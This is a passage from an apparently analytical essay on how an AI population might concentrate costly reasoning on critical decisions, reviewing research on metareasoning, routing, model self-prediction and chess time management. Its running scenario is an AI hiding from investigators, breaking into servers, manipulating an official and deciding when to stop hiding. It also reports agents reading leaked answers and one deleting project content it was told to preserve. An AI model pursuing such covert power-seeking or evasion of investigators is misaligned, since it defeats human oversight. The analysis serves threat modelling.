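| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so using 600 times as many brought almost no benefit. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two oldest models stopped improving earlier on those problems, while newer ones generally kept improving. In a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Hacking may therefore benefit from very heavy token use, which matters for the variant of Karnofsky's scenario in which an AI breaks into servers.

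Much of the benefit of answering repeatedly depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. An AI deciding whether to trust a human ally usually wouldn't learn whether it was right until it had acted.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that scores plateaued among models from every release period he examined. The budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time. His curves mostly compare different models, so they may partly reflect which models use many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues followed the same runs as their budgets grew.

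He also compared extra reasoning with extra training. On a test of doctoral-level science, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with the full amount reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget. An AI population limited to a weak model might therefore be unable to answer its hardest questions well enough, however much reasoning it used.

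Agents may plateau partly because they commit to a strategy too early. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent made about 90% of its gains on a school mathematics test in the first half of its token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agent used extra tokens to refine its original strategy but didn't find a better one.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a partial remedy. They ran agents for up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space, and rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale, which is used for game players and predicts the expected score from the difference in ratings. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one adds 400 points, because the best solution overall comes from the larger set ten times out of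 eleven. As their budgets grew, the agents at first improved faster than this rate but later fell behind it.

For one agent on the packing problem, the change came at 38 million tokens. With a total budget of 100 million tokens, three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which means they would produce the better solution about 82% of the time. They beat ten short sessions by 355 points. For a critical decision, it may therefore be better to start afresh a few times than to extend a single line of reasoning. But the packing problem had an automatic score for choosing the best solution, and a planner deciding when to stop hiding would not have one.

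## Knowing in advance which decisions deserve long thought

Reasoning hard at just a few steps saves compute only if the planner can identify those steps before reasoning about them. Metareasoning is reasoning about whether and how long to reason. Metareasoning theory includes an ideal rule for choosing when to think, but following it usually takes more compute than it saves.

### The value of a computation

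The theory began in 1966, when Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay for information before choosing. Matheson noted in 1968 that the same approach could guide the choice of what to compute (Hay, Russell and colleagues, *Selecting Computations*, 2012). In *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman defined the value of extra computation as the improvement it brings minus its cost. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a general theory on this idea in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) and used it to control a program that played the board game Othello.

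Their value of computation (VOC) is:

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is the planner's current beliefs, and c is a computation, such as a run of extended reasoning. U(a | b) is the utility the planner expects from action a given beliefs b, and "max" selects the action with the highest expected utility. The computation changes the beliefs from b to b′. The planner can't know b′ in advance, so E averages over the possible values, weighted by their probability. The last term is the cost of the computation, in the same units as utility. An ideal planner runs the computation with the highest value, and acts once no computation has a positive value.

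Suppose a planner must choose between two companies that rent out servers. Company A is worth $10,000 to the plan. Company B is equally likely to be worth $7,000 or $9,000, and finding out which would take $500 of reasoning. B is worth less than A either way, so the planner would choose A with or without the reasoning, and the reasoning would have a net value of −$500.

Now suppose B is equally likely to be worth $2,000 or $14,000. Its average is still $8,000, so a planner that doesn't reason still chooses A. But reasoning would lead to B half the time, for $14,000, and to A the other half, for $10,000. The average rises to $12,000, and the value of the reasoning is $12,000 − $10,000 − $500, or $1,500. To tell this choice from the earlier one, a planner needs some idea of how wrong its estimate of B could be, as well as the averages.

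The reasoning must also be reliable. If it were right about B only 60% of the time, a favourable answer would raise B's expected worth to $9,200, and the planner would still choose A. The reasoning can change the choice only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

A decision can have a positive value of computation (VOC) without being critical. The planner estimates VOC beforehand, as an average, but a decision is critical only if reasoning would change the choice. If a wrong choice would cost $10 million, and there is a 1% chance that reasoning would prevent it, the reasoning is worth up to $100,000, even though it changes nothing 99 times in 100. A planner with a lot to lose should therefore think hard about many decisions that turn out to be routine.

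### Why the ideal rule costs too much

Dividing time between several problems is difficult even when the planner knows exactly what each hour of thought will achieve. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper company planning its delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing time, the company should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which cuts its costs by 2.5 units. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which cuts them by 4. Because one more hour changes the whole allocation, the company can't decide hour by hour. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method always solves large cases quickly.

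The problem is easy if each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before. This is true when accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, so a planner in that case can divide its compute in proportion to importance. But many algorithms make no progress during a set-up phase, and others stall until they switch to a new method.

If the planner doesn't know what the results of its thinking will be, it also has to plan what to think about next. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot can dig at one of three sites, which may hold gold, silver or copper, and has five units of time for tests. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if the silver is there and for copper if it isn't. Finding even the first step of such a plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the newspaper problem.

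Choosing when to think, or metareasoning, also takes computation. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, proved that for a broad class of planning problems, making this choice perfectly is at most polynomially harder than solving the original problem. The difficulty therefore doesn't grow exponentially, but the choice still takes appreciably more work than the original problem, and setting it up may mean solving that problem first. The planner also has to decide how long to spend on the choice, which itself takes time, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, concludes that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because a planner without it could reach the same solution with less computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

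One way to stop the regress is to do the metareasoning in advance. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) propose that designers look for the program that performs best on a given machine, instead of expecting the program to choose every computation perfectly. A driver who always checks the mirror before turning doesn't work out each time whether the look is worthwhile. Training a language model to judge how long to reason follows the same principle. The developer trains the model once, and every copy can use the result.

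### One-step lookahead and learned stopping rules

The most common shortcut, one-step lookahead, values each computation as if it were the last before acting. This can make a planner stop too early. Suppose the planner choosing between A and the riskier version of B can buy short thoughts at $10 each, and each is right about B 60% of the time. A single thought can't change the choice, so one-step lookahead values it at −$10 and the planner chooses A without thinking further. But if two independent thoughts both pointed to B, the chance that B was worth $14,000 would rise to 69%, enough to justify switching. On average, buying two thoughts raises the expected value of the choice by $80 and costs $20.

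Lin and colleagues tested one-step lookahead on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid. They defined the metareasoning gap to measure how much the agent could gain by thinking at the right times. The gap is the expected cost of following the agent's rough initial plan, divided by the expected cost if it chose perfectly when to think. They couldn't compute the perfect choices, so they instead used the expected cost of the best plan for an agent whose thinking adds no cost, which gives an upper limit on the gap.

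The limit ranged from 1.8 to 11.3. In the simplest world, where the limit was over 10, one-step lookahead beat every fixed schedule of thinking they tried. In a world where the limit was 3.8, wind blew the agent away from its goal while it thought. Lookahead gained little there, and thinking for one to three steps at the start was close to the best policy. Looking more than one step ahead generally made the results worse, because errors in predicting the benefit of thought accumulated.

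Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, trained a program to decide when to stop thinking. The program learned how to weigh two estimates, the benefit of one more thought and the benefit of knowing everything, because the benefit of further thought should lie between them. On a yes-or-no prediction problem, it came within about 5% of the best possible result and beat one-step lookahead by 20% on average. On a choice between two and five options, perfect metareasoning scored 0.66, the learned rule 0.65, one-step lookahead 0.60, and thinking for as long as possible 0.20. But these problems were small, and the program knew in advance what a thought could reveal and how likely each result was, which a planner deciding whether to trust a human ally does not know.

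### Training language models to choose how long to reason

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) presents RaM, a training method based on the value of computation. RaM scores a passage of reasoning by how much it raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. For each question, RaM samples four passages from the model and trains it on those that score above the question's average.

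RaM used 23 to 45% fewer tokens than the methods it was compared with, at similar or better accuracy. An earlier version of the paper reported 20 to 37%. A three-billion-parameter model trained with RaM wrote an average of 72 tokens for questions it could already answer without reasoning, and 145 for the others. The ordinary chat version of the model wrote about 220 for both. MIT's *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* describes another method that adapts to difficulty, and reports savings of up to half.

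These savings are far smaller than the 99-fold saving that perfect selection could bring if 1% of steps were critical. The questions in the RaM tests were short, and even the standard methods used only a few hundred tokens on each, so there was little to save. RaM also gives every question equal weight, so it teaches a model where reasoning improves the answer, but not where a wrong answer would do the most damage. De Sabbata and colleagues didn't test RaM on agents.

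Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small model to predict how many tokens a problem would need before starting on it. Each test had three mathematics problems and a shared limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens. For each problem, the model had to predict whether the solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, or else skip it. With the harder problems first and a limit of 512 tokens, the trained model solved an average of 0.93 problems per test, up from 0.15 before training. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model over 400 times larger, solved 0.49. When the limit was 1,024 tokens and the problems came in mixed order, DeepSeek did better, solving 1.33 problems per test while the trained model solved 1.13.

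The predicted length matched the actual length 87 to 92% of the time. This may overstate how well the model predicted difficulty, because training rewarded correct answers only when their length matched the prediction, and a model can earn that reward partly by adjusting its answer to fit the predicted length. The test papers also showed all the problems at the start, and none depended on another. In a long plan, most later decisions aren't visible at the start, and many depend on how earlier ones turn out.

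### Whether models can predict their own failures

If a model could predict when its quick response was likely to be wrong, it could use extended reasoning only in those cases. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), even the most capable models tested were poor at predicting how hard a question would be for them. *ZIP-RC* addresses this weakness with a method that predicts, as a model writes, its chance of success and how much more computation it will need.

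Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, using tasks it had an even chance of being able to do. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many and roughly broke even. The models' decisions made sense given their inflated estimates.

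On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models judged their chances of success no better than other models. Barkan and colleagues argue that poor self-knowledge limits some of the present risk from misaligned AI, because an agent that misjudges its chances will attempt things that fail and expose it. They warn that models' self-knowledge could improve quickly.

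In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information.

Small models seem to be the worst at predicting their own success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two small models did so by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This is a problem for an AI population that tries to save money by letting a small model do the routine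 work and decide when to call a stronger one.

Uniform overconfidence is easy to correct, because if every estimate is 15 points too high, the planner can subtract 15. A model that gives the same estimate for tasks it will solve and tasks it won't is harder to correct. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may judge themselves better. The tests also measured only whether models could foresee failure, not whether models could tell which failures mattered or which ones extended reasoning would prevent.

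### False alarms and missed decisions

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when critical decisions are rare. Suppose a plan has 10 critical decisions and 990 routine steps, and a detector catches 95% of the critical decisions but also flags 10% of the routine steps. On average, it flags 9.5 critical decisions and 99 routine steps. About 11% of all steps then get extended reasoning, and 91% of that reasoning goes to false alarms. If a quick response costs $0.01 and extended reasoning costs $100 per step, the average step costs $10.86, compared with $1.01 under perfect detection. Even with the false alarms, the plan costs about one-ninth as much as one that uses extended reasoning at every step.

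The detector also misses one critical decision in 20, which is one step in 2,000. The chance that it misses none in 1,000 steps is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%.

The planner could lower the detector's threshold to miss fewer critical decisions, but this would produce more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for a detector that gives every step a warning score, assuming the scores for routine steps and for critical decisions follow bell curves of the same width.

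| Critical decisions caught | Routine steps flagged | Average cost of a step | Chance of no miss in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | $2.65 | 14% |
| 95% | 10% | $10.86 | 61% |
| 99% | 27% | $28.15 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 57% | $56.95 | 99% |

Even with this very good detector, a 99% chance of catching every critical decision takes more than half as much computation as reasoning hard at every step. The detector would score a randomly chosen critical decision above a randomly chosen routine step 98% of the time.

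A second check could remove many of the false alarms. If each step the 95% detector flagged first got $1 of reasoning, and this cleared 90% of the false alarms, the average cost would fall from $10.86 to about $2. But if the check also wrongly cleared 5% of the critical decisions, the chance of catching every critical decision would fall from 61% to 38%. A missed decision matters less if the plan can recover from it.

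### Decisions that look routine

The hardest decisions to identify are those that look routine but deserve long thought. A planner's estimate of the value of thinking depends on its current beliefs, which may be wrong. If the planner renting servers believes that B is worth either $7,000 or $9,000, it will calculate that reasoning is worth −$500, even if B is really worth $14,000. For an AI population in hiding, such a decision might be whether to send an ordinary message to a supplier whom investigators have started to question.

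Language models can make mistakes that give no outward sign. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small Apple model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, which made it almost useless as a warning. A program that used only features visible to users did no better than chance at identifying confident errors.

A quick first look can often show that a decision is less settled than it seems. The planner can ask for several quick answers and reason for longer if they disagree. In the tests on the Apple model, agreement among five answers was a better guide to errors than any signal from a single answer. On mathematics problems, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the best single-answer signal, the length of the response. Five answers at one cent each cost five cents, compared with $100 for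 extended reasoning. Another quick check is to ask a model to search for faults, which gave the best-calibrated estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' tests.

But 79% is well below the 98% scored by the detector in the table. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with a 79% score would have to flag about 70% of routine steps to catch 95% of critical decisions. This estimate is rough because the 79% score comes from one small model and concerns wrong answers, not critical decisions.

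Disagreement between answers also reveals only the mistakes a model makes inconsistently. If a model gets a question wrong half the time, five independent answers will all be wrong only about 3% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, all five will agree on that answer 95% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such repeated mistakes self-consistent errors, and counts an error as one if the model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked the question 15 more times.

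A planner could guard against such errors by reasoning hard about every decision of certain kinds, such as those it can't undo, however simple they look. But this rule protects it only against the kinds of danger it has anticipated. Consulting more copies of the same model would add little, because they would tend to repeat the error. A model with different training might detect it, but the AI population would then have to trust that model with its plans.

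## AI agents that mix cheap and expensive reasoning

Developers already build AI agents that use expensive reasoning for only part of a task. Some let the user choose an effort level for each request. Others try a cheap model first and bring in a stronger one if necessary, have a strong model plan the work for cheaper models to carry out, or let a cheap model consult a stronger one. These systems show how much selective reasoning saves in practice and how much it lowers the success rate.

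### Choosing an effort level for each request

Users choose an effort level before they know whether the extra reasoning will help. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this choice on eight models. Its agent tests were Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents carry out 89 tasks by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro, in which they repair software projects.

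Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but on Terminal-Bench every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. Going from high to xhigh effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on another test suggested that chance could explain such failures.

On easy tasks, extra reasoning effort was mostly wasted. Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The model took about twice as many turns and reread its growing history at each turn. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna took four times as many turns without reasoning as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

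Higher effort also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to look up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro left the official fix in some projects' histories, and the model read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%.

Low effort seems to hurt agents most when they have to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents search for the right way to use a set of tools across five consecutive tasks. Going from low to high effort raised one model's completion rate from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% when the environment changed along the way. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games fits this pattern. As in those games, low effort could also be less efficient. Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort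 than at medium or high.

Extra reasoning can worsen an agent's performance when it has to react quickly. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on 36 tasks in the video game League of Legends, which doesn't pause while they reason. GPT-6 Astra completed nine tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. Its responses took more than twice as long at high effort as at low. The two other models also did best at low effort, though the differences were only a task or two. In the robot-control tests of *Embo-Harness* (2026), higher effort generally helped, but medium effort beat high.

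Sun and colleagues also let models choose their own effort from the task description, but this did not consistently beat choosing at random. A simple rule called laddering worked better. The agent starts at its lowest effort and retries at its highest only if an outside check finds that it failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% at fixed top effort to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. All eight models solved more tasks with laddering, though it raised the cost for four of them. Laddering had an advantage in this comparison because it allows two attempts at a task, while fixed top effort allows one.

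### Setting a budget for each question

Researchers have also tried to adjust the amount of computation for each question. This work builds on a 2024 result from Snell and colleagues, who showed that allocating inference compute well could improve results more than using a larger model.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, let a model answer each question between one and 16 times and took the most common answer. For each question x, their ideal rule chooses the number of answers, b, that maximises

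Acc(x, b) − λ · C(b)

Acc(x, b) is the chance that the most common of b answers to x is right, C(b) is the computation needed to produce those answers, and λ sets how heavily computation is penalized. Raising λ far enough brings average computation within the compute budget.

Following this rule exactly would require running the model at every budget first. Zhai and colleagues therefore trained a small program to predict the best budget from easily computed features, such as the question's length and wording. With an average budget of three answers, DeepSeek-V3 got 57.5% of competition mathematics questions right, compared with 53.4% with random budgets and 58.6% under the ideal rule.

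Under the ideal rule, the model gave a single answer to easy questions and to those it had almost no chance of solving. It used the most compute on questions of medium difficulty.

In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a second model to score each step of a solution and direct computation towards the most promising attempts. This raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 71.2% to 81.4%. The best fixed settings also reached 81.4%, but the adaptive method didn't require finding those settings first. The gains were weaker on the hardest problems, where the second model sometimes scored plausible but wrong solutions above correct ones.

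*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that tries every question once, then retries only the unsolved ones, using solved questions as examples. This worked better than spreading attempts evenly, but the main results used the correct answers to decide which questions were solved, which makes it easier to know when to stop. On a science test, the method still outperformed the alternatives when it instead stopped once more than 75% of a model's answers agreed.

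### Trying a cheap model first

A router chooses between a cheap and an expensive model. A cascade runs the cheap model first and switches to the expensive one if the answer seems poor. FrugalGPT, an early cascade from 2023, used a scoring program to decide whether to keep each answer.

These methods save less on long agent tasks than one might expect. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested several of them with Gemini 3 Flash at low effort as the cheap model and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort as the expensive one. On 50 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, Flash alone succeeded 18% of the time for $11.48, and Pro alone succeeded 62% of the time for $45.90.

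| Method | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FrugalGPT (cascade) | 31.3% | $22.61 |
| RouteLLM (router) | 30.0% | $25.03 |
| AutoMix (cascade in which the cheap model checks itself) | 52.0% | $59.68 |

For the same money, sending a random share of the tasks to Pro would have done slightly better than FrugalGPT and clearly better than RouteLLM. AutoMix cost more than using Pro for everything and solved fewer tasks, presumably because it often made a cheap attempt that failed and then an expensive one.

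Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Router* that a router can't judge how hard a repair will be from its description alone, because similar bug reports can come from a typing error or from a fault that runs through many files. Their system lets the cheap model work for three turns. A trained scorer then reads what the model has found and estimates how likely it is to succeed. If the estimate is low, the expensive model starts from the beginning without seeing the cheap model's reasoning, which can lead it into the same mistakes.

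Son and colleagues rate routers on how many tasks they solve across the whole range of spending. A rating of 1 would mean matching the expensive model's success at the cheap model's price. With one pair of models, letting the router read the first three turns raised its rating from about 0.63 to 0.78. At some settings, the two models together solved more tasks than the expensive model alone, because each could solve some tasks that the other couldn't. But a user would have to pick one of those settings in advance.

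The paper also proves that seeing the first few turns never makes an ideal router's choices worse on average. The proof leaves out the cost of those turns, so a router could still lose money if it escalated most tasks anyway.

Other routers choose a model at every step. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests whether a cheaper model can take over a step by checking whether the whole run still succeeds in the same number of steps. This comes close to measuring q, the critical fraction, for tasks with a clear pass or fail. However, a step that passes when the other steps use expensive models might fail if they use cheaper ones too. *MTRouter* (2026) also points out that a poor choice of model at one step may not ruin the outcome until dozens of steps later.

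The benefit of escalating also depends on how much better the stronger model is. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a local model with three billion parameters nearly matched the stronger model's success rate, so escalating could add little, but it could help smaller local models much more.

### A strong planner with cheaper workers

An expensive model can also delegate parts of a task to cheaper models. In *Delegent* (2026), a leading model plans the work, decides what to delegate and writes the final answer, while small models on a local chip do the searching. The leading model receives only their final reports, which keeps its history short and reduces the cost of rereading it, but it has to judge each report without seeing everything the small model saw.

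A system that mixes cheap and expensive models can perform as well as one that uses the expensive model throughout. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a team of agents that operate a phone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in the central role and a small Qwen model in all the others, the success rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than with Gemini in every role, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The cost per task fell only from $1.26 to $1.12, probably because the central role accounted for most of the spending.

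Teams of small models have saved more. *Dr. MAS* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter checker with two 3-billion-parameter workers performed almost as well on search tasks as three 7-billion-parameter models, and cost 42% less. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that the size of the workers hardly mattered once the planner used reasoning. A team with an 8-billion-parameter planner scored about 23% on a set of research questions whether its workers had 1.7 billion or 32 billion parameters. That score is low, so the planner may have been too weak to make use of better workers.

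Choosing workers well can increase success and reduce cost. *AOrchestra* (2026) reports that rewriting the planner's instructions based on earlier runs raised accuracy on the same research questions from 72% to 75%, while the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

A separate planning stage is wasteful if the worker would do as well without it. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested models that wrote a plan and then carried it out themselves. Planning hardly changed the accuracy of the GPT-5.6 models or Claude Opus 5, but it multiplied the overhead by 2.5 to 4 for GPT-5.6 and by 9 to 15 for Opus 5. In *Embo-Harness*, a separate planning call slowed the robot without making it more successful.

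### A cheap worker that consults an adviser

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that lets its cheaper Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, carry out a task and consult the stronger Opus when they meet a decision they can't resolve. Opus typically replies with a plan of 400 to 700 tokens, and the cheaper model continues.

On BrowseComp, a web research test, Opus's advice raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. Haiku with advice still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less. On a software test, Sonnet with advice scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 12% less. Part of that saving may have come from switching off Sonnet's own reasoning, which was on only in the runs without advice. Anthropic gives no scores for Opus alone, so it is unclear how close either combination came to matching it.

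Sowietzki and colleagues made that comparison with ARIA, a system in which a separate program decides when Gemini 3 Flash should consult Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program can request advice before a new instruction, when progress stalls, or just before the work is submitted, up to four times per task. It learned from training tasks when advice tended to lead to success, with a fixed penalty for each consultation. Its decisions depend on how far the task has progressed, whether errors have appeared and whether Pro has already given advice, but not on Flash's own confidence.

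| Test | Flash alone | ARIA | Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 18.0%, $11.48 | 48.0%, $22.09 | 62.0%, $45.90 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 21.3%, $9.76 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 51.3%, $60.99 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5%, $5.07 | 93.3%, $7.77 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

Success depended heavily on the timing of advice. On the software repairs, ARIA consulted Pro an average of 2.8 times per task and succeeded 48% of the time. Consulting at random moments, about 2.5 times per task, led to success 28% of the time. The best moments also varied with the work. Just over half of ARIA's consultations on software repairs came at the final stage, while 82% of those in customer service came in the middle of the job.

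When the cheap model's own system controlled calls to Pro, it made them too rarely and too late. On software repairs, it called Pro about 0.4 times per task, mostly in the final third of the task, and succeeded 29% of the time. Barkan and colleagues found the same weakness when models had to predict their own success.

In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on software repairs, the main cause was that Flash received relevant advice but didn't act on it. A population of AI copies would face the same problem if low-compute copies couldn't follow a high-compute copy's instructions.

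*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a few decisions can determine the outcome. It identified points in software repairs where an agent had to choose between approaches. When a cheap model was told which one to take at each point, its success rate on 41 tasks rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. When a trained adviser made the choices instead, the rate was 33.7%. But the decision points came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so the agent didn't have to find the important choices itself.

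### How close the mixtures come to the expensive system

Most mixtures that match the expensive system have an outside check or keep the expensive model in charge. Laddering matched or beat fixed top effort on every test, but it required a way to tell when the first attempt had failed. The phone agents matched the all-Gemini team, but they kept the expensive model in the central role and saved only 11%.

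With a cheap model in charge, ARIA clearly outperformed that model alone but didn't match the expensive one, Pro. It closed 68% of the gap between them in software repair, 44% in command-line work and 81% in customer service. Even in customer service, where it came closest, it failed about four times as often as Pro alone (6.7% of tasks against 1.7%). If one failure would ruin a plan, this difference could matter more than cutting the cost by two-thirds.

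None of these experiments could have shown a saving as large as the 99-fold one in the earlier example with a q of 1%, which assumed that extended reasoning cost 10,000 times as much as a quick response. In Sowietzki and colleagues' tests, using Pro throughout cost only four to six times as much as using Flash, so no mixture could have saved more than that. ARIA cost between a third and a half as much as Pro. A wider price gap would allow larger savings, but a much cheaper model would probably also fail at more of the routine steps.

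### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests have no opponent. In the software repair tests, nobody changes the code to defeat the agent, and τ²-bench simulates customers who want their problems solved. An AI population trying to gain power would deal with people who might be looking for signs that it was doing so.

Many of the savings also depend on the agent being able to fail and try again. Laddering and cascades start with a quick attempt and use expensive reasoning only when that attempt looks bad. Suppose an AI tries to persuade an official to approve a purchase, and its quick attempt has a 20% chance of arousing suspicion. Laddering leaves that risk at 20%, however good the second attempt is, because the official sees the first one. Consulting an adviser before sending the message could reduce the risk.

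An agent trying to gain power would also lack the feedback on success that agents get in these tests, and checking its own work is a poor substitute. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project without damaging the rest of it. The model passed at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but rewrote the project's history and deleted a part that it was supposed to preserve.

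ARIA also learned when advice was useful from 20 to 50 training tasks for each test. Sowietzki and colleagues found that it gained most where similar decisions recurred from task to task, and less on the more varied Terminal-Bench. AI copies could likewise get plenty of practice at ordinary business, such as renting servers or writing to suppliers, but they would have far fewer chances to learn when to stop hiding.

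## What timed chess and Go show about concentrating thought

In timed board games, unlike in most tests of AI agents, a player can't take a move back, has limited thinking time for the whole game, and faces an opponent who benefits from every mistake. A game-playing program, or engine, does a roughly constant amount of computation per second, so dividing its time among moves is much like dividing inference compute among the steps of a plan. Games are easier than a plan to gain power, because both players see the whole position, the rules never change, and a strong engine can measure afterwards how much each move mattered.

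### How an engine divides its clock

The simplest time limit gives each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game, and a player who uses it up loses. An engine can divide its remaining time by the number of moves it still expects to make. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Baier and Winands, 2015) used this rule as the starting point for its experiments. A Go program with 30 seconds for the game and 71 moves to make would spend about 0.42 seconds on the first move, then recalculate before each later move.

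Splitting time evenly among moves means treating them as equally important, which strong human players don't do. Baier and Winands cite Hyatt's observation that chess grandmasters play standard openings quickly, think longest just after the opening, and then speed up. They also cite Donninger's advice that players and programs spend considerable time before a crucial move, which he considered the most important rule of timing and the hardest to follow.

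Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, sets an optimum and a maximum time before it starts to search. In a 2025 version of its code, the formulas give an optimum of about 16 seconds (2.6% of the clock) and a maximum of about 104 seconds for the first move of a ten-minute game. On move 31 with five minutes left, the optimum would again be about 16 seconds, or 5.4% of the remaining time.

Stockfish adjusts the optimum time as it searches. It works in rounds, each looking one step further ahead, and ends each round with a preferred move. If that move has stayed the same for more than eight rounds, Stockfish roughly halves the optimum. If the move keeps changing, the optimum grows, and a single change in the latest round can nearly triple it. Stockfish also searches for longer when it rates its position worse than before. It stops at the adjusted optimum or the maximum, whichever comes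 first.

If a chess engine keeps preferring the same move as it searches, this suggests that more search wouldn't change the move and so would have no value. NextChessMove's *Simplify time management a bit* reproduces a developer's calculation that a move that has stayed in first place for ten rounds has been the engine's choice for 99.9% of the search time. This follows if each round takes about twice as long as the one before.

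The rules don't always produce sensible timing. In *Stockfish time management*, Berger posted a 2024 game with two hours per player in which Stockfish spent 28 minutes on its first move and had used nearly three-quarters of its time by its eleventh. Berger suspected the developers had tested the timing rules on games with unbalanced openings, where early moves matter more. Stockfish won the game anyway, and another forum member replied that a few selected games prove little. If Berger is right, an AI that learned when to reason on one kind of task could similarly mistime its reasoning on another.

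Some engines are instead designed to put equal effort into every move. LCZero's *PR1195* describes a design for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. The design was meant to keep the tree the same total size at every move. The engine can reuse part of the tree from its previous move, so it needs less new computation when more of the old tree still applies.

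### How much better timing helped

The programs in Baier and Winands's experiments use Monte Carlo tree search. They simulate many games from the current position, concentrate on the moves that do well, and play the move they have tried most often. The most successful timing rule, called STOP, ends the search when the second-most-tried move is unlikely to catch up.

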